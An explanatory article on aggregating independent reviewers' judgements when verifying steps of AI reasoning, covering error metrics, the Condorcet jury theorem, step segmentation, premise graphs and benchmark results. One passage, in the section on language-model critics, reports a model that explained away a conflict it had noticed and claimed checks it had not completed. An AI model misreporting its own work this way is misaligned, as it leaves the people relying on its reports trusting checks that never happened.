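# Aggregating independent reviewers' judgements when verifying AI reasoning steps

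## What a reasoning step is and how a reviewer can be wrong about it

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually works through a hard question in writing before it answers. Each step in this reasoning is an intermediate claim that can be false, so people who build and study these systems check the steps as well as the answer. The checker may be a second language model, a process reward model (a model trained to score each reasoning step), a program such as a calculator, or a person. All of them make mistakes, so people ask several and combine their judgements. How much this helps depends on what each checker gets wrong and how often.

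### A short example

A train leaves at 9:40, arrives at 11:10 and averages 60 kilometres an hour. Does it travel more than 80 kilometres? A model might answer in four steps:

1. Distance equals average speed multiplied by time.
2. From 9:40 to 11:10 is 1 hour and 40 minutes.
3. The train therefore travels 60 × 1⅔ = 100 kilometres.
4. Since 100 is greater than 80, the answer is yes.

The answer is right, but step 2 is wrong. The journey takes an hour and a half, so the train travels 90 kilometres. The error doesn't affect the answer only because 90 is also more than 80. If the question had asked about 95 kilometres, the same working would have given a wrong answer.

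A step is a piece of reasoning that a reviewer judges as a whole. A reviewer is anything that gives a verdict on a step (papers also write verifier, judge, critic or monitor), and a flag is a verdict that the step is wrong. Suppose one language model re-reads the times and flags step 2, while a second passes all four steps. A calculator program recomputes the multiplication in step 3, gets 100, and gives no verdict on the other steps. A panel is a group of reviewers whose verdicts on the same step are combined. On step 2, this panel has one flag and one pass.

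Step 3 is harder to classify because its arithmetic is right but its distance is wrong. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that the correctness of later steps becomes debatable after a first mistake, so *ProcessBench*, their set of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, marks only the earliest error in each solution. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) follows strict competition marking and counts any step that relies on an earlier mistake as wrong. By that rule, steps 2, 3 and 4 of the train solution are all wrong.

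Papers also differ in how they treat gaps in an argument. Pandit and colleagues give no credit to a step that applies a theorem without adequate support. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a study of physics solutions, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) do not count a plausible claim as false merely because its justification is incomplete. They also do not penalise a model for trying an approach and dropping it, but they do count any false claim made along the way. A reviewer's error rate always depends on rules like these, so rates from different papers are only roughly comparable.

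### Why a correct answer is not enough

The check that takes the least effort compares the final answer with a known one. The train solution passes that check, and so do many real solutions that contain faults. Zheng and colleagues collected solutions from twelve open models of the Qwen and Llama families, all released in 2024, and had mathematicians look for the first error in each. Among the solutions with correct final answers, the share containing a faulty step rose steeply as the problems got harder.

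| Problem set | Level | Solutions with a correct answer | Of these, with a faulty step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

These shares exclude about 30% of the material, which Zheng and colleagues discarded mostly because the experts could not agree on it. They also describe models that are now two years old.

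The closest figure for 2026 comes from Yeadon and colleagues, who gave 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions that reached the correct answer, 24 (15.6%) contained a false step. The subject, the questions and the definition of an error all differ from those behind the 51.8% figure, so the lower rate doesn't show that false steps have become less common.

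The effects of the 24 errors on their solutions are more informative than the percentage. Eight were in an exploratory branch or were repaired before the conclusion. Seven concerned side claims that the question had not asked for, and another seven were calculation slips that left the result unchanged. In one of those slips, an extra factor entered both halves of a derivation and squared to one. Only two errors broke the argument for the answer. One of these two resembles the train example. A model was asked how many of certain eigenvalues lie below 14, and it claimed that they came in exactly equal pairs. The pair in question is actually about 11.79 and 11.85, but both values are below 14, so the count was right.

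Longer reasoning seems to contain many such harmless errors. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped how the steps of 1,260 model-written solutions and arguments depend on one another. In models trained to reason at length, most erroneous steps were not used to derive the final answer, and the models often corrected themselves midway. A reviewer can therefore be right to flag a step even when the solution as a whole should be accepted.

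Checking only the final answer still passes the two broken arguments along with the 22 harmless slips, because the final answer doesn't distinguish them. It also requires an answer key, which a proof doesn't have in the usual sense, and 78.5% of the samples in Hard2Verify are open-ended problems of that sort. Where a key exists, it may be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues found a defective reference answer in 16 of the 99 physics questions they examined closely.

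### Measuring a reviewer's errors

A reviewer can pass a wrong step or flag a correct one, and the two mistakes need separate numbers. The detection rate, *D*, is the share of wrong steps that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of correct steps that it flags. A third number, the base rate *b*, is the share of all steps that are wrong, and it belongs to the material under review. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, mixes the three:

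accuracy = *b* × *D* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *F*)

When errors are rare, *b* is small and the first term is close to zero. A reviewer that approves every step without reading it has *D* = 0 and *F* = 0, so its accuracy is 1 − *b*, or 95% when 5% of steps are wrong.

Real reviewers come close to this. Pandit and colleagues had experts grade 1,860 steps that three leading models of 2025 wrote for recent Olympiad problems. The experts marked 780 steps wrong, a base rate of 42%. The table below gives two reviewers' measured rates on those steps. The last column is calculated by assuming that each reviewer's two rates stay the same when only 5% of the steps are wrong.

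| Reviewer | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced F1 | Accuracy, 42% of steps wrong | Accuracy, 5% of steps wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 58.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.1% | 1.6% | 18.4 | 61.4% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 5.7% | 85.8 | 87.8% | 93.6% |

GPT-5 catches almost eight times as many errors as Llama-3.3-70B, but it ranks below both Llama and the reviewer that does nothing in the last column.

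Balanced F1, the remaining column, is the usual remedy. It is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of correct steps that the reviewer passes:

balanced F1 = 2 × *D* × (1 − *F*) / (*D* + 1 − *F*)

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a reviewer needs both rates to be high to score well. A reviewer that flags nearly everything scores poorly, as does one that flags nothing. In the physics study, deepseek-v4flash flagged 94.5% of all solutions. Its detection rate of 97.2% was the highest of eight reviewers, but its false-alarm rate was 92.2%, so its balanced F1 works out to about 14 out of 100.

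Some papers instead report balanced accuracy, the ordinary average of the same two rates. It is less strict, and a reviewer that approves everything scores 50%. Yeadon and colleagues calculated that an answer check that flagged exactly the solutions whose answers disagreed with the key would score 88.8% on their 237 solutions. None of their eight language models scored as high without the key, but the answer check would have missed all 24 faulty solutions with correct answers.

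Zheng and colleagues call their balanced measure "F1", as do Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *LSR-Ben*, a test set for logic and science. The ordinary F1 score instead combines recall with precision, which changes with the base rate. If 5% of steps are wrong and "correct" is the class of interest, a reviewer that approves every step gets an ordinary F1 of 97 and a balanced F1 of zero. Pandit and colleagues introduced the name "balanced F1" to avoid this confusion.

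Papers also disagree about which class is "positive". Yeadon and colleagues treat an error as positive, so their sensitivity is the detection rate. Pandit and colleagues treat a correct step as positive, so their true positive rate is the share of correct steps passed, and their true negative rate is the detection rate. Llama-3.3-70B's true positive rate of 98.4% therefore means that it seldom rejects correct steps. Under the opposite convention, the same rate would mean that it catches nearly every error.

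Benchmarks also differ in what earns credit on a faulty solution. ProcessBench and LSR-Ben require the reviewer to identify the step where the first error occurs, and a flag in the wrong place counts as a miss. Scores under this rule are low. On the physics part of LSR-Ben, GPT-5.5 located the first error in 41.3% of flawed solutions and passed 72.8% of sound ones, for a balanced F1 of 52.7. On abductive reasoning (inferring causes from observations), the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM800K-7B located the error in 1.0% of flawed solutions and passed 93.1% of sound ones. Reviewers like this one, which approve nearly everything, are still in use and are easy to mistake for good ones.

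Balanced F1 is also limited because it leaves out the base rate, so it does not show how likely a flag is to be right. If 50 of 1,000 steps were wrong, GPT-5, at the rates in the table, would flag 39 of them and about 54 of the 950 correct steps, so fewer than half of its flags would be right. On the Olympiad steps, where errors are common, about 91% of its flags were right.

### Two senses of "independent"

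People who set up panels usually want independent reviewers, but "independent" has two meanings that are easily confused. In the procedural sense, no reviewer sees another's verdict before giving its own, which an organiser can guarantee by querying each reviewer separately.

The other condition is that reviewers are conditionally independent, meaning that among steps of the same true status, correct or wrong, one reviewer's verdict doesn't help predict another's. The definition compares steps of the same status because good reviewers often agree by being right, which is welcome, while shared mistakes are harmful. If two reviewers each miss 20% of wrong steps and their misses are unrelated, both miss 4% of wrong steps. If they miss the same steps, that figure is 20%, and the second reviewer catches no wrong step that the first missed.

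Questioning reviewers separately does not make their errors independent. Yeadon and colleagues showed this with an experiment designed for another purpose. They gave seven language models, one at a time, 82 physics solutions with faulty reasoning and a wrong answer. Alongside each solution, the model saw an answer labelled as known to be correct, which was the true answer in one version and the solution's own wrong answer in the other. Models flagged solutions less often in the second version, by 66 percentage points on average, and the rate fell for all seven. Showing a false "known" answer beside a sound solution raised the rate by 58 points, again with an increase for all seven models.

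No model in that experiment knew what the others had decided, yet one bad input was enough to push them the same way. Such inputs can occur naturally, since 16 of the 99 questions had defective reference answers. Organisers can arrange in advance for reviewers to judge without knowing each other's decisions, but they have to measure whether the reviewers' errors are unrelated.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

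The classic argument for panels, made by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, assumes that votes are statistically independent. He considered a group choosing by majority between two options, one of them correct, where every voter has the same probability *p* of being right. If *p* is above one half, adding voters (in pairs, to avoid ties) makes the majority more likely to be right, and that probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, so the best group is a single voter.

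If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 78.4% of the time, a vote of five 83.7%, and a vote of nine about 90%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 35.2% of the time and a vote of nine 26.7%.

Two extra voters can change a majority decision only when all but one of the existing voters split evenly and the last one decides. In that case, they correct a wrong decision if the deciding voter is wrong and both of them are right, which has probability (1 − *p*)*p*². They overturn a right decision if the deciding voter is right and both of them are wrong, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*)². The first probability is larger exactly when *p* exceeds one half.

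Condorcet's theorem assigns each reviewer a single accuracy, but a reviewer of reasoning steps has one accuracy on wrong steps and another on correct steps. A majority of independent reviewers improves on a single reviewer for wrong steps only if their detection rate is above one half, and for correct steps only if their false-alarm rate is below one half. Overall accuracy above one half can hide a failure of the first condition. Llama-3.3-70B judged 61% of the Olympiad steps correctly but detected only 10.1% of the wrong ones. Three independent reviewers with that detection rate would produce a majority against a wrong step only 2.9% of the time, and nine would do so about once in a thousand. With three reviewers at GPT-5's detection rate of 79%, the majority would detect 88% of wrong steps.

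Many tested reviewers do not meet that threshold. Only seven of the 29 models that Pandit and colleagues evaluated detected more than half of the wrong steps. In the 2026 physics study, where eight reviewers judged whole solutions without the answer key, only Llama-3.3-70B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5 met both conditions. Llama-3.3-70B fails badly on Olympiad proofs, however, which suggests that competence has to be established for each kind of material.

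The theorem's other assumptions are no more reliable. The assumption of equal competence fails whenever a panel mixes strong and weak members. If one voter is right 90% of the time and two are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 79% of the time, so the strong voter would do better alone. Independence can fail even when the organiser carefully keeps voters apart. If three voters are each right 70% of the time and always make the same mistakes, their majority is also right 70% of the time.

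## Dividing the reasoning into steps that can be checked

Condorcet's voters all answer the same question, but reviewers of a written argument may not. One may judge a sentence while another judges the whole paragraph, or one may accept a step that relies on an earlier error while another rejects it. They can then disagree even if they agree about the mathematics, and adding reviewers doesn't fix this. Before the review starts, the organiser has to decide what counts as one step, which earlier steps a reviewer may rely on, and what makes a step wrong.

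### Where a step begins and ends

Researchers have no standard definition of a step. *TRACES* (2026), a study of stopping a model's reasoning early, lists four ways of dividing reasoning: by token or sentence, by paragraph, by having the model write special markers as it goes, and by asking a model to divide the text. Most systems divide the text at every blank line, which takes very little computation.

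Blank lines reflect a model's layout habits and often don't match the logical steps. In one solution that Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reproduce in *StepWiser*, a small Qwen model put blank lines around its equations, so one "step" was just the words "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" and the next was the equation itself. The introductory words contain nothing for a reviewer to judge. Blank lines can also fall inside a piece of code or a list of cases, as Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Jury*. Other models use so few blank lines that one paragraph contains several pieces of reasoning.

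Some evidence supports splitting reasoning at blank lines. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) sorted paragraphs of model reasoning by the kind of mental process they contained, and 82.2% contained exactly one. In a sample of 100 reasoning chains, splitting by sentence instead raised that share from 73.2% to 89.0%, but it also raised the number of units per chain from 112 to 182. However, a paragraph with only one kind of process can still contain several claims. A paragraph of pure calculation, for example, may contain six equations.

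For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues removed all the line breaks from each solution and asked a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to insert new ones at logical boundaries. The model also changed the wording in fewer than 0.5% of cases, so they discarded any solution whose final answer had changed. Xiong and colleagues were stricter. They had a model divide each solution eight times and kept only the versions that reproduced the original text exactly. They then trained the solving models on these examples to mark their own steps. The average number of steps fell from 9.6 to 6.0 for the smaller of two models and from 9.9 to 6.8 for the larger, with no loss of accuracy on mathematics problems.

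Wang and colleagues avoid using a model to divide the text into steps, because it may divide the same text differently on different runs. They cut at a blank line only when it follows a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. Using the author's existing divisions is simpler still. The instructions in *AbductionBench* (2026) are to keep any numbering or bullets in the original and otherwise to treat each inference as a step. Whatever the method, the organiser should divide the text once and give every reviewer the same numbered steps.

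A step that is too small lacks the context needed to judge it, and one that is too large puts several claims under one verdict. Reviewers can't judge "This gives 100 kilometres" without the speed and the time. If an organiser merges steps 2 and 3 of the train example, a flag no longer shows whether the journey time or the multiplication is wrong. Two reviewers might flag the merged step for different reasons, one of them mistaken, and a vote would count them as agreeing. Step size also changes the base rate of false steps. If one step in ten contains a false claim, the rate is 10%, but merging the steps in pairs raises it to 20%. A sensible default is one claim that can be true or false, together with the reason or calculation offered for it.

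### Linking each step to its premises

A step rarely depends on everything before it. In the train example, step 3 uses the formula in step 1 and the time in step 2, while step 2 uses only the timetable. A directed acyclic graph records these dependencies with an arrow from each premise to the step that uses it, and the arrows never form a loop. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), an arrow from one step to another means that the second needs the first one's answer, not just that it comes later in the text.

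If the author has not declared the premises, a model can look for them. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to check it. On competition problems, Llama 3.1 70B found 96.8% of the true premises, but only 69.8% of the premises it listed were correct. Listing unnecessary premises is better than missing true ones, because an unnecessary premise is a distraction, while a missing one can make a sound step impossible to verify. Checking each step against its premises alone raised the accuracy of error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points. To keep doubtful links, the extraction prompt in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) instructs the model to rate its confidence in each link and drop only those below 0.3.

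A program should check the form of the graph, such as whether it contains a cycle, because an exact check is consistent and doesn't reject correct graphs. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) found that a language model caught nearly all structural defects but also wrongly flagged almost one in ten correct graphs, and sometimes gave different results on identical input.

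### Graph of Verification

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Graph of Verification*, turn such a graph into a checking procedure. One of their examples concerns a shop that buys 4,000 gallons of milk at $3.50 a gallon, finds that two-fifths has expired, and returns it for a refund. The solution contains three given facts and three conclusions:

- P1: the price is $3.50 a gallon.
- P2: the shop bought 4,000 gallons.
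- P3: two-fifths of the milk had expired.
- C1, from P1 and P2: the total cost was $14,000.
- C2, from P2 and P3: 800 gallons had expired.
- C3, from P1 and C2: the refund is $2,800.

The procedure orders the items so that premises always come before the steps that use them. A language model checks the given facts against the problem and then each conclusion against its premises. A conclusion passes only if all its premises have passed and the model accepts the inference. Here checking stops at C2, because two-fifths of 4,000 is 1,600. The graph also shows that C3 doesn't use C1, so a mistake in the total cost would not have affected the refund.

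Fang and colleagues can check each statement separately or group consecutive statements into a "node block", such as a paragraph. Checking a single block that contains every statement is the same as reading the whole solution in the ordinary way.

One test of checking single statements used number triangles, in which a solver adds neighbouring numbers repeatedly until one is left. With eight starting numbers there are 28 additions. Qwen2.5-72B scored a balanced F1 of 49.5 when it read all of them together and 98.1 when it checked them one by one. With two starting numbers there is only one addition, and dividing the work brought no gain.

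For ordinary written solutions, they treated each paragraph as a block and showed the model all earlier paragraphs that had passed. The table gives results for five of their six models on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench. Each cell shows the figure for checking the whole solution at once, then the figure for checking it paragraph by paragraph.

| Model | Sound solutions passed | First error located | Balanced F1 |
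|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.0% → 74.9% | 25.4% → 30.1% | 32.7 → 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90.0% → 79.9% | 22.4% → 55.0% | 35.9 → 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88.5% → 84.0% | 33.7% → 49.4% | 48.9 → 62.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.0% → 64.6% | 30.9% → 57.0% | 46.0 → 60.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.1% → 67.2% | 47.3% → 57.6% | 56.8 → 62.0 |

All five models located more errors, but four of them also rejected more sound solutions. Llama-3.3-70B rejected 35% of them, up from 10%. Sound solutions in this set average 8.7 paragraphs, and a false alarm on any paragraph rejects the whole solution. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 5% per paragraph would produce a rejection rate like Llama's.

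Dividing the solution helped Qwen2.5-32B much more than voting repeatedly on the whole. Zheng and colleagues' majority vote over eight readings of the whole solution by the same model scored 40.0, compared with 65.2 for checking by paragraph. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger ones may gain less. Checking piece by piece cost 3.6 times as much as a single reading on grade-school problems and 9.5 times as much on the triangles.

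Fang and colleagues also compared their method with that of Mukherjee and colleagues, which shows the reviewer only the extracted premises. On MATH problems, Qwen2.5-32B scored 49.4 when it read whole solutions, 66.5 with extracted premises and 72.7 with all the earlier paragraphs. Fang and colleagues attribute the gap between the two methods to unreliable premise extraction. That is plausible, but they also use different prompts and error checks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

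Their prompt labels the earlier paragraphs "correct", which is a weakness. If the model has missed an error in one of them, it then receives a false statement as established fact.

### Solver Agent's review of a single entry

Extracting premises is unnecessary if the author declares them while writing. Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno (2026) built *Solver Agent*, a system for calculations in theoretical physics, this way. Its main model records each assumption, derivation or result as a separate ledger entry, with a list of the earlier entries it depends on. The model also records its interpretations of the problem as assumptions.

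When the main model considers an entry pivotal, it sends the entry to a separate reviewer model. The reviewer receives only the full text of that entry and of its declared dependencies. It restates the claim in its own words, examines whether the dependencies support it, and attempts an independent check, for instance by deriving the result another way or testing a special case with its own software. It then accepts or rejects the entry and gives its reasons, with a counterexample if it found one. After a rejection, the main model must add a corrected entry and redo any work that relied on the old one. The old entry stays in the ledger, marked as rejected.

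A reviewer who sees only the declared premises is more likely to notice that something is missing than one who sees the whole solution and may fill the gap from memory without realising it. However, the main model selects which entries to send, and it may not identify its doubtful steps as pivotal. A later review of the complete ledger may catch them. Morgensztern and colleagues present the system as an inspectable way of working and do not treat acceptance of an entry as proof that it is correct.

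Together, the two designs suggest that reviewers can work from the premises alone when the author has declared them, but that it is safer to show the earlier text as well when a model has to guess the premises from loose prose.

### When an earlier step is wrong

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the problem of inherited errors with a solution that finds *x* = 2 when it should find *x* = 3. Suppose the task is to calculate *xy* + 10, given that 2*x* = 6 and *y* + 1 = 5. A model writes four steps:

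1. 2*x* = 6, so *x* = 2.
2. *y* + 1 = 5, so *y* = 4.
3. *xy* = 2 × 4 = 8.
4. *xy* + 10 = 19.

Step 1 is wrong. Step 2 is right and doesn't involve *x*. Step 3 multiplies correctly but uses the wrong *x*. Step 4 inherits the wrong product and adds a slip of its own, since 8 + 10 is 18. The right answer is 22. Three conventions give different verdicts on these steps:

| Step | First error only | Strict | Premises taken as true |
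|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2 | Not judged | Correct | Correct |
| 3 | Not judged | Wrong | Correct |
| 4 | Not judged | Wrong | Wrong |

Marking only the first error, as ProcessBench does, suits benchmarks, as well as systems that restart a solution from the point where it failed. It takes the least labelling, but it misses later errors, such as the slip in step 4.

Hard2Verify uses the strict convention, which suits grading finished proofs, where nothing that rests on a false statement should earn credit. Its drawback for a panel is that one mistake by a reviewer can produce several wrong verdicts. A reviewer who misses the error in step 1 will probably also pass step 3, which relies on it.

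Taking the premises as true suits a panel best. Reviewers can work on all the steps at once, and each flag marks a fault that someone can repair at that step. A program can also derive the other two sets of verdicts from theirs. The first wrong step is the same under all three conventions, because nothing before it is wrong. For the strict verdicts, the program follows the arrows from each wrong step and marks everything that depends on it. Mukherjee and colleagues use this method to separate "native" errors, which arise in the step itself, from "accumulation" errors, which the step inherits. The method needs a complete graph. If step 1 is wrong and the arrow from it to step 3 is missing, step 3 will wrongly count as correct.

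This convention also requires a separate check of every fact taken from the problem or a source document, because a reviewer who accepts all premises would never catch a misreading. Such misreadings matter a great deal in law. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) labels premises and conclusions separately and has a category for correct conclusions drawn from false premises.

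Asking for a verdict on every step can help even when only the first error matters. Pandit and colleagues compared asking reviewers directly for the first error with asking for a verdict on every step and then picking out the first step judged wrong. The second method raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced F1 from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered the score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2 to 33.6. They advise testing both methods on each reviewer.

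### Missing justification

A step may be true but poorly supported. In one Hard2Verify solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim after proving it for a single input. The human annotators marked the step wrong, while Seed-OSS-36B passed it without mentioning the gap.

Pandit and colleagues' rules for such cases are specific enough to copy. If a step claims that a second case follows "by a similar argument", the annotator must check that the earlier argument applies to the second case. If the proof of an intermediate result leaves out a case, the annotator assigns the error to the step that states the result. If the whole proof leaves out a case, the annotator assigns the error to the last step, because the missing text has no step of its own.

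Whether a gap in the reasoning should count as an error depends on the purpose. In a proof it should, because the reader is asking for the support. In a calculation where only the result matters, a true statement with a thin explanation may be acceptable. Reviewers should therefore report "unsupported" separately from "wrong", and the organiser should decide before the vote whether "unsupported" counts as a flag.

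### The instruction for one step

The instruction below assumes that reviewers take the premises as true. It combines Solver Agent's restatement and independent check, *StepWiser*'s analysis before the verdict, and *Reasoning Jury*'s requirement for specific, quoted evidence. The combination is new, so an organiser should try it first on steps whose correct verdicts are known.

More detailed instructions don't necessarily make a reviewer more accurate. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 with the benchmark's short prompt and 83.9 with Wang and colleagues' longer one. But explanations of the faults can help a model correct its solutions. When a model retried 877 solutions that the jury had flagged, it got 76.2% right when given a description of each fault and its severity, compared with 71.2% when given only the locations of the faulty steps.

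> You will receive one step of an argument, the premises it relies on, and any part of the problem or source that it uses. Judge only this step, and write your analysis before your verdict. First, restate the step's claim in your own words. Take the listed premises as true. If you doubt one, say so in a separate note, but do not let the doubt change your verdict. If the step reports a fact from the problem or a source, compare it with the original text. Then check whether the claim follows. Redo any calculation, by a different route if you can, or test the claim on a simple case. If the step uses a theorem, check that its conditions hold. If it appeals to a similar argument, check that the argument applies here too. If the step needs an unlisted premise, name it, but do not fill the gap yourself. Finally, choose one verdict: "correct"; "wrong"; "unsupported", if the claim may be true but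 the reasons given do not establish it; or "cannot judge", if you lack the material or the expertise. If you choose "wrong" or "unsupported", quote the words at fault, explain the problem, and give a counterexample if you have one. If your comment could apply unchanged to a different problem, rewrite it.

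## Choosing reviewers with different specialisms

Reviewers given the same step and the same instruction can miss different errors because they check the step in different ways. A calculator program recomputes a number, a proof checker applies the rules of a formal language, and a language model reads the text. An organiser who knows what each kind of reviewer tends to miss can add another kind that catches it.

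### Process reward models

Process reward models usually score steps between 0 and 1, and a score below a chosen threshold counts as a flag. They normally give no explanation. Developers train them in two main ways. In the first, people label steps as right or wrong and the model learns to predict their labels. In the second, which needs no human labels, a language model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and a program records how often it reaches the known answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step's score is 0.75.

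The second method can reward false steps. In the train example, a model that continues from the wrong journey time will still conclude that the train travels more than 80 kilometres, so the false step would get a high score. Pandit and colleagues criticise process reward models in general for this, though the criticism applies less to those trained on human labels.

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, tested which errors these models miss. They built most of their 6,216 cases by having GPT-4o insert a particular type of error into a correct mathematics solution. Random guessing scores 50 on their scale. The best open process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.6 on false statements made with great confidence, but only 60.3 on missing conditions and 50.4 on redundant steps. People scored above 80 on all three. A redundant step is usually harmless, but a missing condition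 can invalidate a proof. Many of the models also tended to approve steps whether or not they were correct. ReasonEval-7B, for example, accepted 95.5% of correct steps but caught only 21.2% of wrong ones.

### Language models as critics

A language model working as a critic writes an analysis and then a verdict. It can review almost any subject and explain what is wrong, but it often accepts plausible claims that have too little support. For example, Seed-OSS-36B accepted a generalisation that Gemini 2.5 Pro had made without proof.

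A critic can also misreport its own checks. *VADE* (2026) describes a test in which the open model Qwen3.8-27B redid 81 steps of a finance task, some of which involved checking other work. The model explained away a conflict it had noticed and reported checks it had not completed. An organiser should therefore ask for the working or program output as well as the statement that a check succeeded.

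More reasoning time helps. On Hard2Verify, raising gpt-oss-120B from low to high reasoning effort increased its balanced F1 from 61.5 to 74.6.

### Calculation and formal proof

Programs can check arithmetic exactly. The system in *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) has a language model extract each formula from a step, then runs the calculation and compares the two sides. This check can't detect a wrong formula or false numbers, as step 3 of the train example showed. Symbolic algebra software has a similar limit, since it may simplify *x*²/*x* to *x* without recording that *x* must not be zero.

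A formal proof checker, such as Lean or Isabelle, accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of its language. This makes it the most reliable reviewer of whether a conclusion follows, but it certifies only the formal statement, so someone must still check that the statement means what the author intended. In Lean, for instance, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem that uses this subtraction may be formally correct but differ from the original claim. The formal version may also include an extra assumption that makes the theorem easier to prove, or contradictory assumptions, from which anything follows. Whoever compares the two versions therefore has to read the definitions and assumptions as well as the conclusion.

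Translating proofs into formal language is the other obstacle. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (May 2026), Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues noted that formal libraries lacked much of modern mathematics and that formalising research could take months or years. That estimate is quickly becoming outdated as AI systems do more of the translation. The paper's alternative is to have a language model rewrite the proof in ordinary language as short modules with explicit premises and check each one separately, much as in *Graph of Verification*. A further call to the model decides which objections matter.

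They tested this on 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. With one round of checking, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors this way, compared with 54% when it read the proofs directly. In both cases, about three-quarters of its objections matched a referee's. The sample is small, and the rewritten proof can be unfaithful to the original. They added a separate check that each proof addressed the assigned problem.

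### Sources and human experts

A retrieval reviewer finds the source behind a factual claim and compares the two. The comparison takes two checks, as in the fact-checking system tested in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026). A program first confirms that each quotation appears in the cited passage. A language model then judges what the quotation establishes, without knowing whether another model offered it for or against the claim. The first check alone would pass a real quotation that doesn't support the claim.

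Retrieval reviewers may also rely on memory. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence and left only unrelated passages, their procedures still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of claims. A retrieval reviewer will also usually repeat an error in the source.

Tracing the outside knowledge behind each step is useful even in pure mathematics. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes flawed proofs that presented unfamiliar false facts in a rigorous form. In a test with only 21 samples, a reviewer that traced this knowledge rejected all the invalid proofs but failed to verify three valid ones.

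Human experts can notice that an argument has left out something important, and they can judge whether a formal statement captures the intended claim. But they are slow. Annotating 1,860 steps for Hard2Verify took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes a step, including reviews of the labels. Experts also miss errors. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers in which the authors corrected a flawed result after posting the paper online. It makes sense to save experts for the questions that no other reviewer can answer.

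### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Pandit and colleagues' comparison, from October 2025, shows how widely reviewers differ on the same 1,860 steps. These are seven of their 29 models:

| Reviewer | Kind | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Critic | 85.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Critic | 83.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Critic | 74.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Critic | 60.4 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | Process reward model | 60.3 |
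| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Process reward model | 35.5 |

The weakest critics approved almost everything, and critics that were better at solving hard problems generally ranked higher. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen process reward model scored below its 7-billion-parameter version. The larger model had led process reward models on ProcessBench, where it scored 78.3 at finding the first error, but it scored 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify.

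There are few step-level results for newer models, though GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 on these steps, about the same as GPT-5. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested later models in July 2026, but on 888 whole proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. The last column below counts a rejection only if the model's reasons also matched the experts' analysis.

| Reviewer | Flawed proofs rejected | Sound proofs rejected | Balanced F1 | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reasons |
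|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 73.3% | 21.1% | 76.0 | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 21.9% | 74.1 | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 6.0% | 64.4 | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 3.6% | 54.4 | 35.0% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections had wrong or incomplete reasons, so two reviewers on a panel can reject the same proof even though only one has found the fault.

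GPT-5.5 accepted 112 flawed proofs. Two-thirds of these had reasoning errors, such as an unjustified leap or a false claim, and another 22% had structural faults, such as an incomplete argument. The proportions were similar for Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much weaker model that accepted 251 flawed proofs. These proportions depend partly on how common each type of error was, so they aren't detection rates, but they don't suggest that the two models specialise in different errors.

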